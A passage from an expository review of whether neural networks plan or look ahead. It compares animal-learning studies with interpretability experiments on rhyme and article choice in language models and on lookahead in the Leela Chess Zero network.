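Block's chess example bears on whether stored search counts as planning. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. Jones looks like a genius but is only passing on their skill. Ruoss and colleagues' network also got its skill from another player, Stockfish, but Stockfish never evaluated most of the puzzle positions for it. The network had to generalize, which Jones never does. It is more like a student who has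 studied many of a teacher's analyses and can now judge new positions, though perhaps not by calculating variations as the teacher did.

### Apes, ravens and habits

Researchers who study animals have had a similar dispute. In 2006 Mulcahy and Call taught orangutans and bonobos to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let the apes choose between the tool and three useless objects. The apes had to leave the room and could use their choice only when they returned, an hour or 14 hours later. The apes often chose the tool. In 2017 Kabadayi and Osvath reported even better results with ravens, which chose a stone to use in an apparatus or a bottle cap to trade with a person. Both teams concluded that the animals were planning.

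Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both experiments with a learner that can't imagine the future. The learning model, which Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, had introduced, keeps two kinds of memory. One is the value *v* of doing something in a given situation, and the other is the value *w* of the situation itself. When behavior *B* in situation *S* leads to situation *S*′, they change by

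Δ*v*(*S*, *B*) = α[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*, *B*)]

Δ*w*(*S*) = α[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)],

where *u* is an inborn value, such as that of food, and α is the speed of learning.

The second equation passes value backward from the food to whatever came before it. Lind set the value of the food to 6 and α to 0.2. If *w* starts at 0, the first reward raises the value of the apparatus to 1.2. The next time the simulated raven carries the stone to the apparatus, the stone gains a value of 0.24. After enough repetitions, the stone is worth nearly as much as the food. The raven then picks up the stone because of past rewards, without representing how it will use the stone later.

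The simulated animals reproduced the main results. They chose the useful object far more often than chance. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes because they had more training and had learned that the other objects were useless. They also passed up a small treat in favor of the tool, which might look like self-control. When Lind removed *w*, the simulations failed, so the simplest kind of conditioning can't explain the results.

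The fit was worst for a control test in which apes received the reward for bringing back the tool without using it. They brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the simulation predicted. Mulcahy and Call had designed this test to rule out conditioning, but Lind argues that the weaker connection between tool and reward would also have made learning harder. The simulations show only that the experiments can't exclude the possibility that apes and ravens learn this way. *Great apes can defer exchange*, which reports a similar experiment, concedes that its apes may have chosen an object simply because many rewards had followed it.

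Habits can also look like planning in the two-stage task. The player first chooses A, which usually leads to stage *a* but sometimes to *b*, or B, which usually leads to *b* but sometimes to *a*. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a player that follows a fixed rule. It chooses A after a reward at *a* or no reward at *b*, and B otherwise. If it chooses A, lands at *b* by a rare transition and gets a reward, it switches to B, as a planner would. The rule matches the planner's response to the previous round in all four cases (common or rare transition, with or without a reward).

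This habit depends only on the last round, so a researcher can detect it by checking whether earlier rounds also affect the choice. A second habit is harder to detect. The player keeps a running estimate of which stage is currently better and always makes the choice that goes with it. In a simplified version of the task, a player with this habit won about as often as a true planner. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting models of both players to the choices, but they had 100,000 simulated rounds, and the difference in fit was small.

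They think most results with people are safe, because participants usually play only about 200 rounds and know in advance how the task works. Animals need much longer training, which gives them more opportunity to learn such habits.

### Changing the problem

The best behavioral test is to change the problem and see whether choices adjust before the system can learn from the new rewards. Psychologists do this by changing how much an animal wants an outcome. They might train a rat to press one lever for one flavor of food and a second lever for another, then, away from the levers, make the rat ill after it eats the first flavor. Back at the levers, a rat that predicts what each will produce should avoid the first one immediately, while a rat acting from habit should press both as before. The experimenters deliver no food during the test, so the rat can't learn the new values by trying the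 levers. The ape and raven studies lacked this safeguard, because correct choices mostly kept earning rewards.

Animals often pass this test at first, but after long practice they may keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want. One test therefore can't show whether an animal plans in general.

Experimenters can also change what an action does. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-stage task in which the two first-stage choices sometimes swap the places they usually lead to. A fixed habit such as "after a reward on the left, choose up" then stops working, but a planner can adjust once it has noticed the swap.

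A tester can block a route in Blocksworld by limiting the space on the table. Suppose blue is on yellow, red stands beside them, and the table has room for only two blocks. The goal is red on blue on yellow. A model that starts by unstacking everything will have no room on the table for blue. The two-move plan, picking up red and stacking it on blue, still works.

| Method | The goal changes | A route closes or an action has a new effect |
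|---|---|---|
| Recalled plan | Gives the old plan | Gives the old plan |
| Unstacking everything | Succeeds, because the rule works for any goal | Fails if the table is too small |
| Learned values, as in Lind's model | Repeats the old choice until new experience changes the values | Repeats the old choice until new experience changes the values |
| Lookahead that can take in the new facts | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |

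Changing only the goal would therefore not expose the unstacking rule. Changing the table space would expose it, but a model could still pass this small example with a slightly better rule that leaves correctly placed blocks alone. A tester needs several changes that defeat different shortcuts, and should avoid changes likely to have appeared in the training data.

Language models are convenient to test with changed rules because the prompt can state the change and the tester can score a single answer. A failure is harder to interpret for a network that can't receive instructions. If the aim of chess became losing all one's pieces, Ruoss and colleagues' network would keep choosing moves that help it win ordinary chess. So would a network that looked many moves ahead under the ordinary rules, because training had fixed those rules in its parameters. A failure may therefore show only that the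 system can't take the change into account, although a pass is good evidence of lookahead.

### Does the method matter?

Researchers also disagree about what to conclude when a system succeeds without looking ahead. Akam and colleagues reserve "model-based" for strategies that predict what will follow from an action, though they regard the difference between planning and habit as a matter of degree. On a strict version of this view, Lind's simulated ravens do not plan, however often they choose the right tool, and neither does a model that unstacks everything. Block's machine gives a strong reason to examine the process as well as the behavior, since its replies would be as sensible as a person's.

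Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by how far a method generalizes. They warn against going further and treating any unhumanlike method as a sign of incompetence, a mistake they call "mechanistic chauvinism". They consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and because the models learned from human text. They reply that human abilities are a reasonable place to start looking, but that a system can be competent without working the way humans do.

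Block would agree with much of this. He imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds work very differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He objects to his machine because he thinks looking up stored answers is too poor a process to count as intelligence, whether or not it resembles a human one.

Millière and Rathkopf object that a lookup table has no answer for a case outside it. This objection is harder to apply to a complete table. Block's machine has a reply to anything a judge could type in an hour, and a table of all five-block problems would never fail a five-block test. It would fail only when someone added a sixth block.

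Much of the disagreement goes away once we name the competence precisely. Unstacking everything is a general method for Blocksworld, so a model that carries it out reliably is competent at solving Blocksworld problems. That doesn't make it competent at finding short plans, and the rule is useless in Sokoban. Ruoss and colleagues' network is likewise competent at choosing chess moves, whether or not it looks ahead. But the method a system uses still matters for predicting how it will do on a changed problem, because a rule that has worked hundreds of times can fail when the table has no room for more blocks.

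## Evidence of lookahead inside language models

A model can reach the same answers by several methods, so researchers also search its activations for signs of what it will write later. Such signs do not prove that the model has a plan, because later tokens are also predictable when a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as planning a paragraph if someone can decode information about the paragraph from the model's activations before the model writes it. The counting model would meet this definition. In one experiment, the researchers took the activations of Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs, copied them into a fresh run with an empty prompt, and let the model write. In another, they trained a decoder to turn the activations into text. They scored the results by similarity to the paragraph the model had actually written.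 The first method scored 0.43 and the second 0.55, compared with 0.20 for a run given no information and 0.50 for one given the paragraph's first five tokens.

By that measure, the activations hold about as much information about a paragraph as its first five tokens do. Much of that information could be the topic, which the model may have taken from the prompt.

*Before the Choice* (2026) lists three reasons why a decoder might find a model's future options in its activations. The activations may describe the present situation, the model may have worked out the consequences of its options, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct those options itself. In Blocksworld, for example, a good decoder could list the legal moves from a record of which block is on which, even if the model had never computed any of them.

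### Information a model holds but does not use

Dong and colleagues had treated successful probing as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen challenged their study by testing whether a model depends on the information that a probe finds. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. They trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes did well on some models. For Llama 3 8B, their F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer.

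The researchers then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had already chosen a fox and stored the choice there, the replacement should have produced the other animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change. The words before the animal also showed little sign of preparation. One model wrote "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

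The experiment shows that a probe can succeed where changing the activations has little effect. But it doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere, because the model could still read the story's first sentence and might have used it to make the same choice again.

Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for latent planning exclude such cases, because the representation must cause both the later word (forward planning) and the words that prepare for it (backward planning).

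### A planned "rabbit"

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported causal evidence of both kinds of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could write that line by improvising, choosing each word as it came and looking for a rhyme only at the end. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. (A feature is a pattern in the activations that responds to one concept. Researchers find features by training an auxiliary network to break the activations into many such patterns, only a few of which are active at a time.)

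When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The last word changed, and so did the words before it, since "like a starving" suits an animal but not a habit. The researchers also traced the choice of "like" back to the "rabbit" features.

They could also insert a new word. After a first line about moonlight, adding a feature for "green" made the model end the next line with "the meadow's verdant green". When they added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. The line sometimes led up to the word poorly, as in a verse about a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green".

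This is strong evidence of planning in these poems, because the same features controlled both the last word and the words leading up to it. The word "rabbit" also doesn't appear in the first line, so its features were not just carried over from there. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tool missed these features in the other poems or the model did not always plan. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, which outsiders cannot examine.

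### Three studies of rhyme in open models

In 2026 three studies looked for the same behavior in open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They wrote first lines for ten groups of rhyming words and steered the models from one group to another with the vector

*v* = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme).

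Maar and colleagues added *v* at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. In all models except the weakest at rhyming, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as it normally ended in the correct one. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it toward words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

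Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. If the model had chosen the earlier words to prepare for the rhyme, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" should often lead to "light" even without the first line. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. The researchers concluded that all the models planned both forward and backward, though the smaller ones did so more weakly.

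Hanna and Ameisen reached a different conclusion about the Qwen-3 family. They found features for the sounds at the end of the first line, such as a vowel or a final consonant, then reversed those features and amplified the ones for another rhyme. The models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is fairly good, since without steering they rhymed correctly no more than about 60% of the time. They count this switching as forward planning.

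They found little backward planning. Steering changed the middle of the second line, but the new words did not make the new rhyme more likely. When they removed the last word and steered the model toward the new rhyme again, it was as likely to produce that rhyme after the original words as after the steered ones.

A possible reason is that the model had already written most of the second line before features for "near the end of a line" became active and made it look back to the first line for the sound to rhyme with. When the experimenters activated these features early, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual.

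There were exceptions. Qwen-3 14B sometimes activated a feature for "night" early enough to influence the whole phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tried steering ordinary stories with such features. Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the results made sense and contained the chosen word in a suitable context.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined where a model stores an upcoming rhyme and where it uses that information. Using probes, they could decode the rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family they tested. In Gemma 3, the line-break probe's advantage over a probe at the next token grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

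They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. They used five pairs of poems and generated 20 second lines for each. The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer for one token.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
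| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33. The rhyme depended on the last word in earlier layers, and on the line break from around layer 30. Five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between tokens, accounted for about 90% of the peak effect.

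The other large models also had the rhyme in their activations at the line break, but changing it there had almost no effect. Ma and Rui suggest that the sound may be present at the line break because the model attends to the word before it, even if no later step uses the sound from that position. They also caution that patching might make Gemma 3 27B use information it would otherwise ignore.

### Why the three studies disagree

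| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last word or line break, whichever worked better | End of the first line | Last word and line break, compared |
| Main intervention | Add the average difference between two rhyme groups | Reverse one set of sound features and amplify another | Replace activations with those from another poem |
| Test of backward planning | Do the words of the second line lead to the rhyme without the first line? | Do the steered words make the new rhyme more likely than the original words do? | None |
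| Conclusion | Forward and backward planning in all 23 models | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning | Only Gemma 3 27B uses the rhyme at the line break |

Maar and colleagues mostly agree with Ma and Rui about where an intervention can change the rhyme. They too could change it by intervening at the last word in every model, but intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. The apparent disagreement is mostly about what counts as planning.

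If changing the activations at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, that is weak evidence of a plan, because the intervention may have much the same effect as changing the word itself. A model that wrote the second line without a plan and looked back for a rhyme only at the end would also switch to the new rhyme. Evidence at the line break is somewhat stronger, because the model has moved the information to a new place before it starts the second line. But that information could still be a copy of the first line's rhyme sound rather than a choice of the word that will end the second line.

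The open models seem to represent a rhyme sound more often than a specific word, which is a less definite plan than Claude's "rabbit". Maar and colleagues tried steering two Gemma models between the rhyming words "night" and "light". They could change the probability of a particular ending by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

The disagreement over backward planning is more substantial, and a difference in models cannot fully explain it, since Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3. Their measure is more sensitive to slight preparation because deleting the first line removed the main clue to the rhyme, so even a small contribution from the second line could show up. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering toward the new rhyme, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words in between.

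Maar and colleagues' steering may also have changed more than the rhyme. Many words that rhyme with "night" are about light, such as "bright" and "light". An average over lines that end in these words could carry some of that meaning, and a line about light is likely to end in "light" even if the model planned only the line's subject. This should be less of a problem for rhyme groups whose words are less closely related in meaning. Hanna and Ameisen steered with features that were mostly about sound, but their search missed many of the relevant features, so they may have steered too little.

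Together, the studies give good evidence that open models keep track of a coming rhyme and weaker evidence that they build the line around it. Steering with Hanna and Ameisen's sound features and then applying Maar and colleagues' deletion test would help show whether the models are preparing for a rhyme or a subject.

### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Claude's carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They count a feature as planning only if it promotes a particular later token. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output.

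No feature met this standard. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so Nainani and colleagues concluded that it had improvised. The model also had features for sounds such as "et". Under this definition, a model that represented only a sound in advance would count as improvising, though Maar and colleagues might say it was planning a rhyme.

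Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 short programming tasks solved by the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which had additional training to follow requests. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and they could not classify the rest. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. After writing the name of the list, it added a comma because it was going to write an instruction containing "1", Python's index for the second item. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

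The base version of the model, without the instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the six failures had been spread at random across the 24 tasks, they would all have fallen among the planning tasks only about 1% of the time. But the planning tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

In at least one task, the base model looked ahead but failed because it chose the wrong goal. The task asked for a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula contains *n* + 2. The base model had features for the "2" but also for a minus sign, which led it to an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula.

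Some of the evidence for early planning in code is less convincing. In the tetrahedral task, the earliest feature for "2" was in the first layer, at the word "find" near the start of the prompt. A first-layer feature has had little chance to use information from the rest of the problem, so it is hard to see how it could represent a choice of formula. Suppressing it may have disrupted the model's understanding of the task. In other cases, strong suppression made the model write nonsense, and Nainani and colleagues sensibly did not count these cases as evidence of planning.

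### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A model can write a rhyme or a program in many ways, which makes its preparation hard to measure. The choice between "a" and "an" is much simpler because it depends on the sound of the next word. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a researcher on the Anthropic study gives the example of answering a question about someone who studies the stars with "An astronomer", and calls this "very, very small scale planning".

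Hanna and Ameisen tested the choice between "a" and "an" with 458 descriptions of jobs and objects. The correct article was "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. The models smaller than 14B often or always wrote "a" where "an" was correct.

A model might write the wrong article because it can't predict the noun that follows. To check, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article and had the models continue the text. The larger models then wrote the expected noun more than 80% of the time, and the smaller ones also did so fairly often. Even after the wrong article, the best models wrote the expected noun in 30% to 40% of cases, producing phrases like "a accountant". Failure to predict the noun therefore explains only some of the errors.

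The researchers then changed the features for the expected noun at the word "is", just before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely on items that a model had answered correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely on items that it had got wrong, but amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features did not help.

The "accountant" features might have promoted "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the noun features again but prevented later features from responding. Most of the benefit disappeared, and amplification hurt as often as it helped. The noun features therefore seem to work mainly through other features that promote the right article.

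Maar and colleagues also found evidence of this kind of planning in much smaller models. They asked questions whose answers came in pairs, such as "an elephant" and "a whale", and steered models from one answer to the other before the models began to write. In all 23 models, the choice of article shifted to suit the new noun.

The prompts may explain part of the difference. Maar and colleagues always showed the model two solved examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane". Hanna and Ameisen showed one example drawn at random from their data, and that example would contain "a" about three-quarters of the time. A small model that copied the article in the example would seldom write "an". The studies also used different standards, and a model could meet the weaker one by becoming somewhat more likely to write "an", even if it didn't write it reliably.

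### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

The article results have a simpler explanation. The phrase "an accountant" may have appeared so often in a model's training data that the model treats it as one long word. It would then write "an" as the first part of that word, much as it writes "des" before "pair" in "despair", without using the noun to choose the article.

Hanna and Ameisen reply by testing whether models choose correctly between "is" and "are". They gave models problems such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue "is 1". A model is unlikely to have stored "is 1 dog left" as a single unit, and it has to do the subtraction to know which verb is correct.

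The pattern was similar to the one for articles. All the models could write "are", but the two smallest almost never wrote "is" when they should have, and the 4B model wrote it slightly less than half the time. The 8B and 14B models always got it right. The small models could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". Amplifying the features for the upcoming number again made "is" more likely.

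The reply is good but incomplete, because a model could work out that the answer is singular, and so choose the verb, without representing the number 1. Maar and colleagues tried to distinguish between representing the number and representing only that it is singular. They gave Gemma 3 27B questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and steered it from the answer 3 toward the answer 1. On the keys question, the steered model wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never answered "1", so the verb alone could not have changed the number.

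That suggests the steering changed a representation of the number. But across all ten test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time and "1" only 9.0%, so the keys question was far from typical. Steering in the opposite direction changed the verb in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. Those results look more like a direct effect on the verb.

Kim and Lee (2026) answer the single-unit objection more strongly in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* They studied three models with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. In the numbers that represent each token, they found one direction that separated words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. They fitted it to words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour"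 and "university". It classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly.

Kim and Lee then made up 500 tokens that no model had seen and varied only how far each one pointed in that direction. They put the tokens into a Chinese sentence and had the models translate it into English, starting from "I saw". As a token moved toward the vowel end, the models shifted from "a" to "an". The models could not have memorized an article for a word that did not exist. Kim and Lee also report that, before writing the article, the models represent the coming word and use its sound to choose between "a" and "an".

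This shows that even quite small models can match an article to a new word. But the translation task put the word in the prompt, so the models did not have to come up with it, whereas Qwen-3 had to come up with "accountant".

### What amplification shows

Amplifying the noun features helped the 4B and 8B models write "an", which suggests that they may already have had the ability. The features were the models' own, and removing them hurt their performance on items they had answered correctly. Amplifying random features did not produce the same improvement. Strengthening existing features would be unlikely to work so well if it were creating a new ability.

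On the other hand, the experimenters chose the features because they promoted the right noun, so amplifying them supplied part of the answer, as a list of legal moves does in chess. The experiment showed that a strong representation of "accountant" leads to "an", but not that the model could have formed one that strong by itself. The 4B and 8B models had far fewer noun features active on the items they failed, so amplification helped with the step that had gone wrong. The experimenters also amplified the features to five times their usual strength, which may be more than the model ever reaches in ordinary use.

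Replacing one plan with another is a better test, because it doesn't push the model toward the correct answer. Hanna and Ameisen did this in Chinese, where the word between a number and a noun depends on the noun, a little like "head" in "four head of cattle". Using ten sentences, they reduced the features for one sentence's noun and added those for another's. The models switched to the word that suited the new noun in about 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally switched more often. The link from the noun to the earlier word is therefore fairly specific, at least in the larger models.

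This planning doesn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la" for a coming noun, no Qwen-3 model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time. The models had few planning features for these sentences, and changing those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning one kind of task at a time. They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage broader planning, because a model that predicts the wrong article is still given the correct one before it has to predict the noun.

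The 4B and 8B models can thus use a noun to choose an article but do not reliably represent the noun in time. This counts as competence only if ideal conditions may include an experimenter strengthening the right activations, which seems too generous. Changing the prompt without hinting at the noun would be fairer. If the models reliably wrote "an" after seeing one example of each article, as in Maar and colleagues' prompt, that would be much better evidence that the original test had hidden an ability.

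## Game-playing networks that find the right move and play another

A couplet can end well in many ways, so researchers can't easily say which word a language model should be preparing for. But a chess puzzle usually has only one winning move, so they know which future moves to look for in a network's activations and can tell when the network finds the right move but plays a different one. Most of this work has used a network from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program.

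### One token for each square

Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program. The network gives every legal move a probability and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search program uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, then plays the move it explored most. Researchers who study lookahead inside the network switch the search off and take the most probable move, so any lookahead has to happen in a single forward pass. Jenner and colleagues report that the network has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess even without search.

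The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares is a token that can take in information from every other square. To score a move, the network uses the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network would also store a future move on the squares involved in it.

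Leela's developers trained the network to predict which moves a search would explore most. Training therefore favored any method, including lookahead, that could reproduce the search's results in one pass.

### Tracing a move two turns ahead

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If each side's turn counts as one move, the rook move is the third. A player who finds the knight move by looking ahead must have considered moving the rook to h4.

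For the patching experiment described in the first section, the researchers chose alterations to the position that changed Leela's move but hardly affected a weaker network, which made it less likely that they were measuring simple cues. They measured the effect of patching in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the right first move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

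Information stored on h4 still has to reach g6 before it can affect the choice of the knight move. Much of it seems to travel through one attention head in layer 12. The head has 4,096 entries, one for each pairing of squares, that set how much information one square takes from another. Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the entry that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

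The probe for the third move's landing square was 92% accurate on Leela but only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe's own computation does not explain its accuracy on Leela.

The evidence covers a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those a weaker network could solve, then those Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. The last step was sensible because a network that fails may be looking ahead along another line that the researchers can't identify. But because of this filtering, the experiment can't show what lookahead does when Leela fails, or how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the others.

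*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a strong effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others, depending on which moves landed on the same square. A probe could predict the seventh move, which is the network's own move three turns after its first, only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one.

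Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Damaging the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines. However, Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and the dependence on particular patterns of captures suggests specialized routines more than a general search.

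### Solved in the middle layers, lost in the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the failures that Jenner and colleagues had left out. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they read a move from every layer of the network. To get the move from layer 8, for instance, they ran the network normally up to that layer, cancelled everything later layers would add, and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This is a version of the logit lens, which researchers first used on language models. It adds no trained parameters, so it can't learn to solve puzzles itself.

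The later layers generally choose better moves. In a tournament between the layers, the middle ones had ratings of around 1000, the next-to-last layer reached 1670 and the full network 2268. But in some puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at an intermediate layer and not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

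The network also had to give each of its later moves in the winning line a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This shows that the network could finish the line, but not that it had foreseen all of it from the start.

The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet move (one that neither captures nor gives check). Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

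### Lookahead on the puzzles that Leela failed

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles to see whether the network failed because lookahead didn't work in these positions. They counted lookahead as present if patching the third move's landing square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By that standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test, while chance alone would give about 5%. A probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

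They then tested whether the right answer depended on this information. They used 2,068 puzzles in which lookahead was present and the right move was still the top choice at the next-to-last layer. They cut the attention entry that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's, and compared the result with several control cuts.

| Entries cut | Puzzles in which the right move lost first place |
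|---|---|
| The lookahead entry in the layer-12 head | 29.9% |
| The strongest other entry in that head | 5.8% |
| All 4,095 other entries in that head | 9.8% |
| The lookahead entries in two heads | 44.4% |
| The strongest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

The control cuts had some effect because the right move often led by only a small margin. Cutting the lookahead entries had a much larger effect, which is good evidence that the network reached many of these answers by looking ahead.

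In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step. The last feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, then moved it out of first place.

### A late preference for safety

The kind of move the network played instead suggested that it had learned to prefer safe play. Sandmann and colleagues measured this with Stockfish 8, an old chess program whose programmers wrote separate formulas for features such as king safety and threats. If *c* is one of these features and πₗ(*m*) is the probability that layer *l* gives to move *m*, the layer's preference for the feature is

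Δ*c*ₗ = Σ πₗ(*m*) × [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*)],

summed over all legal moves. A layer that gives a 25% probability to a move worth 0.4 pawns of king safety, and the rest to moves that leave it unchanged, has a preference of 0.1.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favored moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

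To test whether this shift caused the failures, the researchers steered the network in the opposite direction. They computed a direction for each feature from ordinary game positions, so the directions contained no puzzle solutions. The best setting, applied at the next-to-last layer, made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering setting made the network solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved, about 1.5% of its earlier successes. The share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Fifty random directions, tuned in the same way, helped much less. Steering might do more harm in ordinary games, where sacrifices are seldom the best move.

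The 71.7% figure overstates how many solutions the network had found and then dropped because of its safety preference. On the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer. These percentages imply that about 240 of the 519 gains came from puzzles the network had never solved. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from bolder play, which helps with puzzles whether or not the network had already found the answer.

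A second steering experiment is better evidence of an override. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network toward attacking the opponent's king as early as layer 2, it solved 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the probability of the right move stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. The early push seems to have worked mainly by weakening whatever normally removes the right move at the end.

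Leela's training might have taught it to choose the safe move in such positions. To check, the researchers ran the kind of search that had produced the training data. The right move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. Preferring safety is presumably a good rule in most games, but the network also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong.

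Leela makes few of these mistakes when its search program is on. It solved 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when the search could examine up to 8 positions and 99.1% when it could examine 2,048.

### Could the middle-layer answers be luck?

A skeptic could argue that the correct moves Sandmann and colleagues found were lucky guesses. The top move changes from layer to layer, and a puzzle counts as forgotten if the top move was correct at any of these layers. The early layers also favor captures, and 98.3% of the solutions begin with a capture, check or sacrifice. A layer with a simple bias toward attacking moves would get some of them right without looking ahead.

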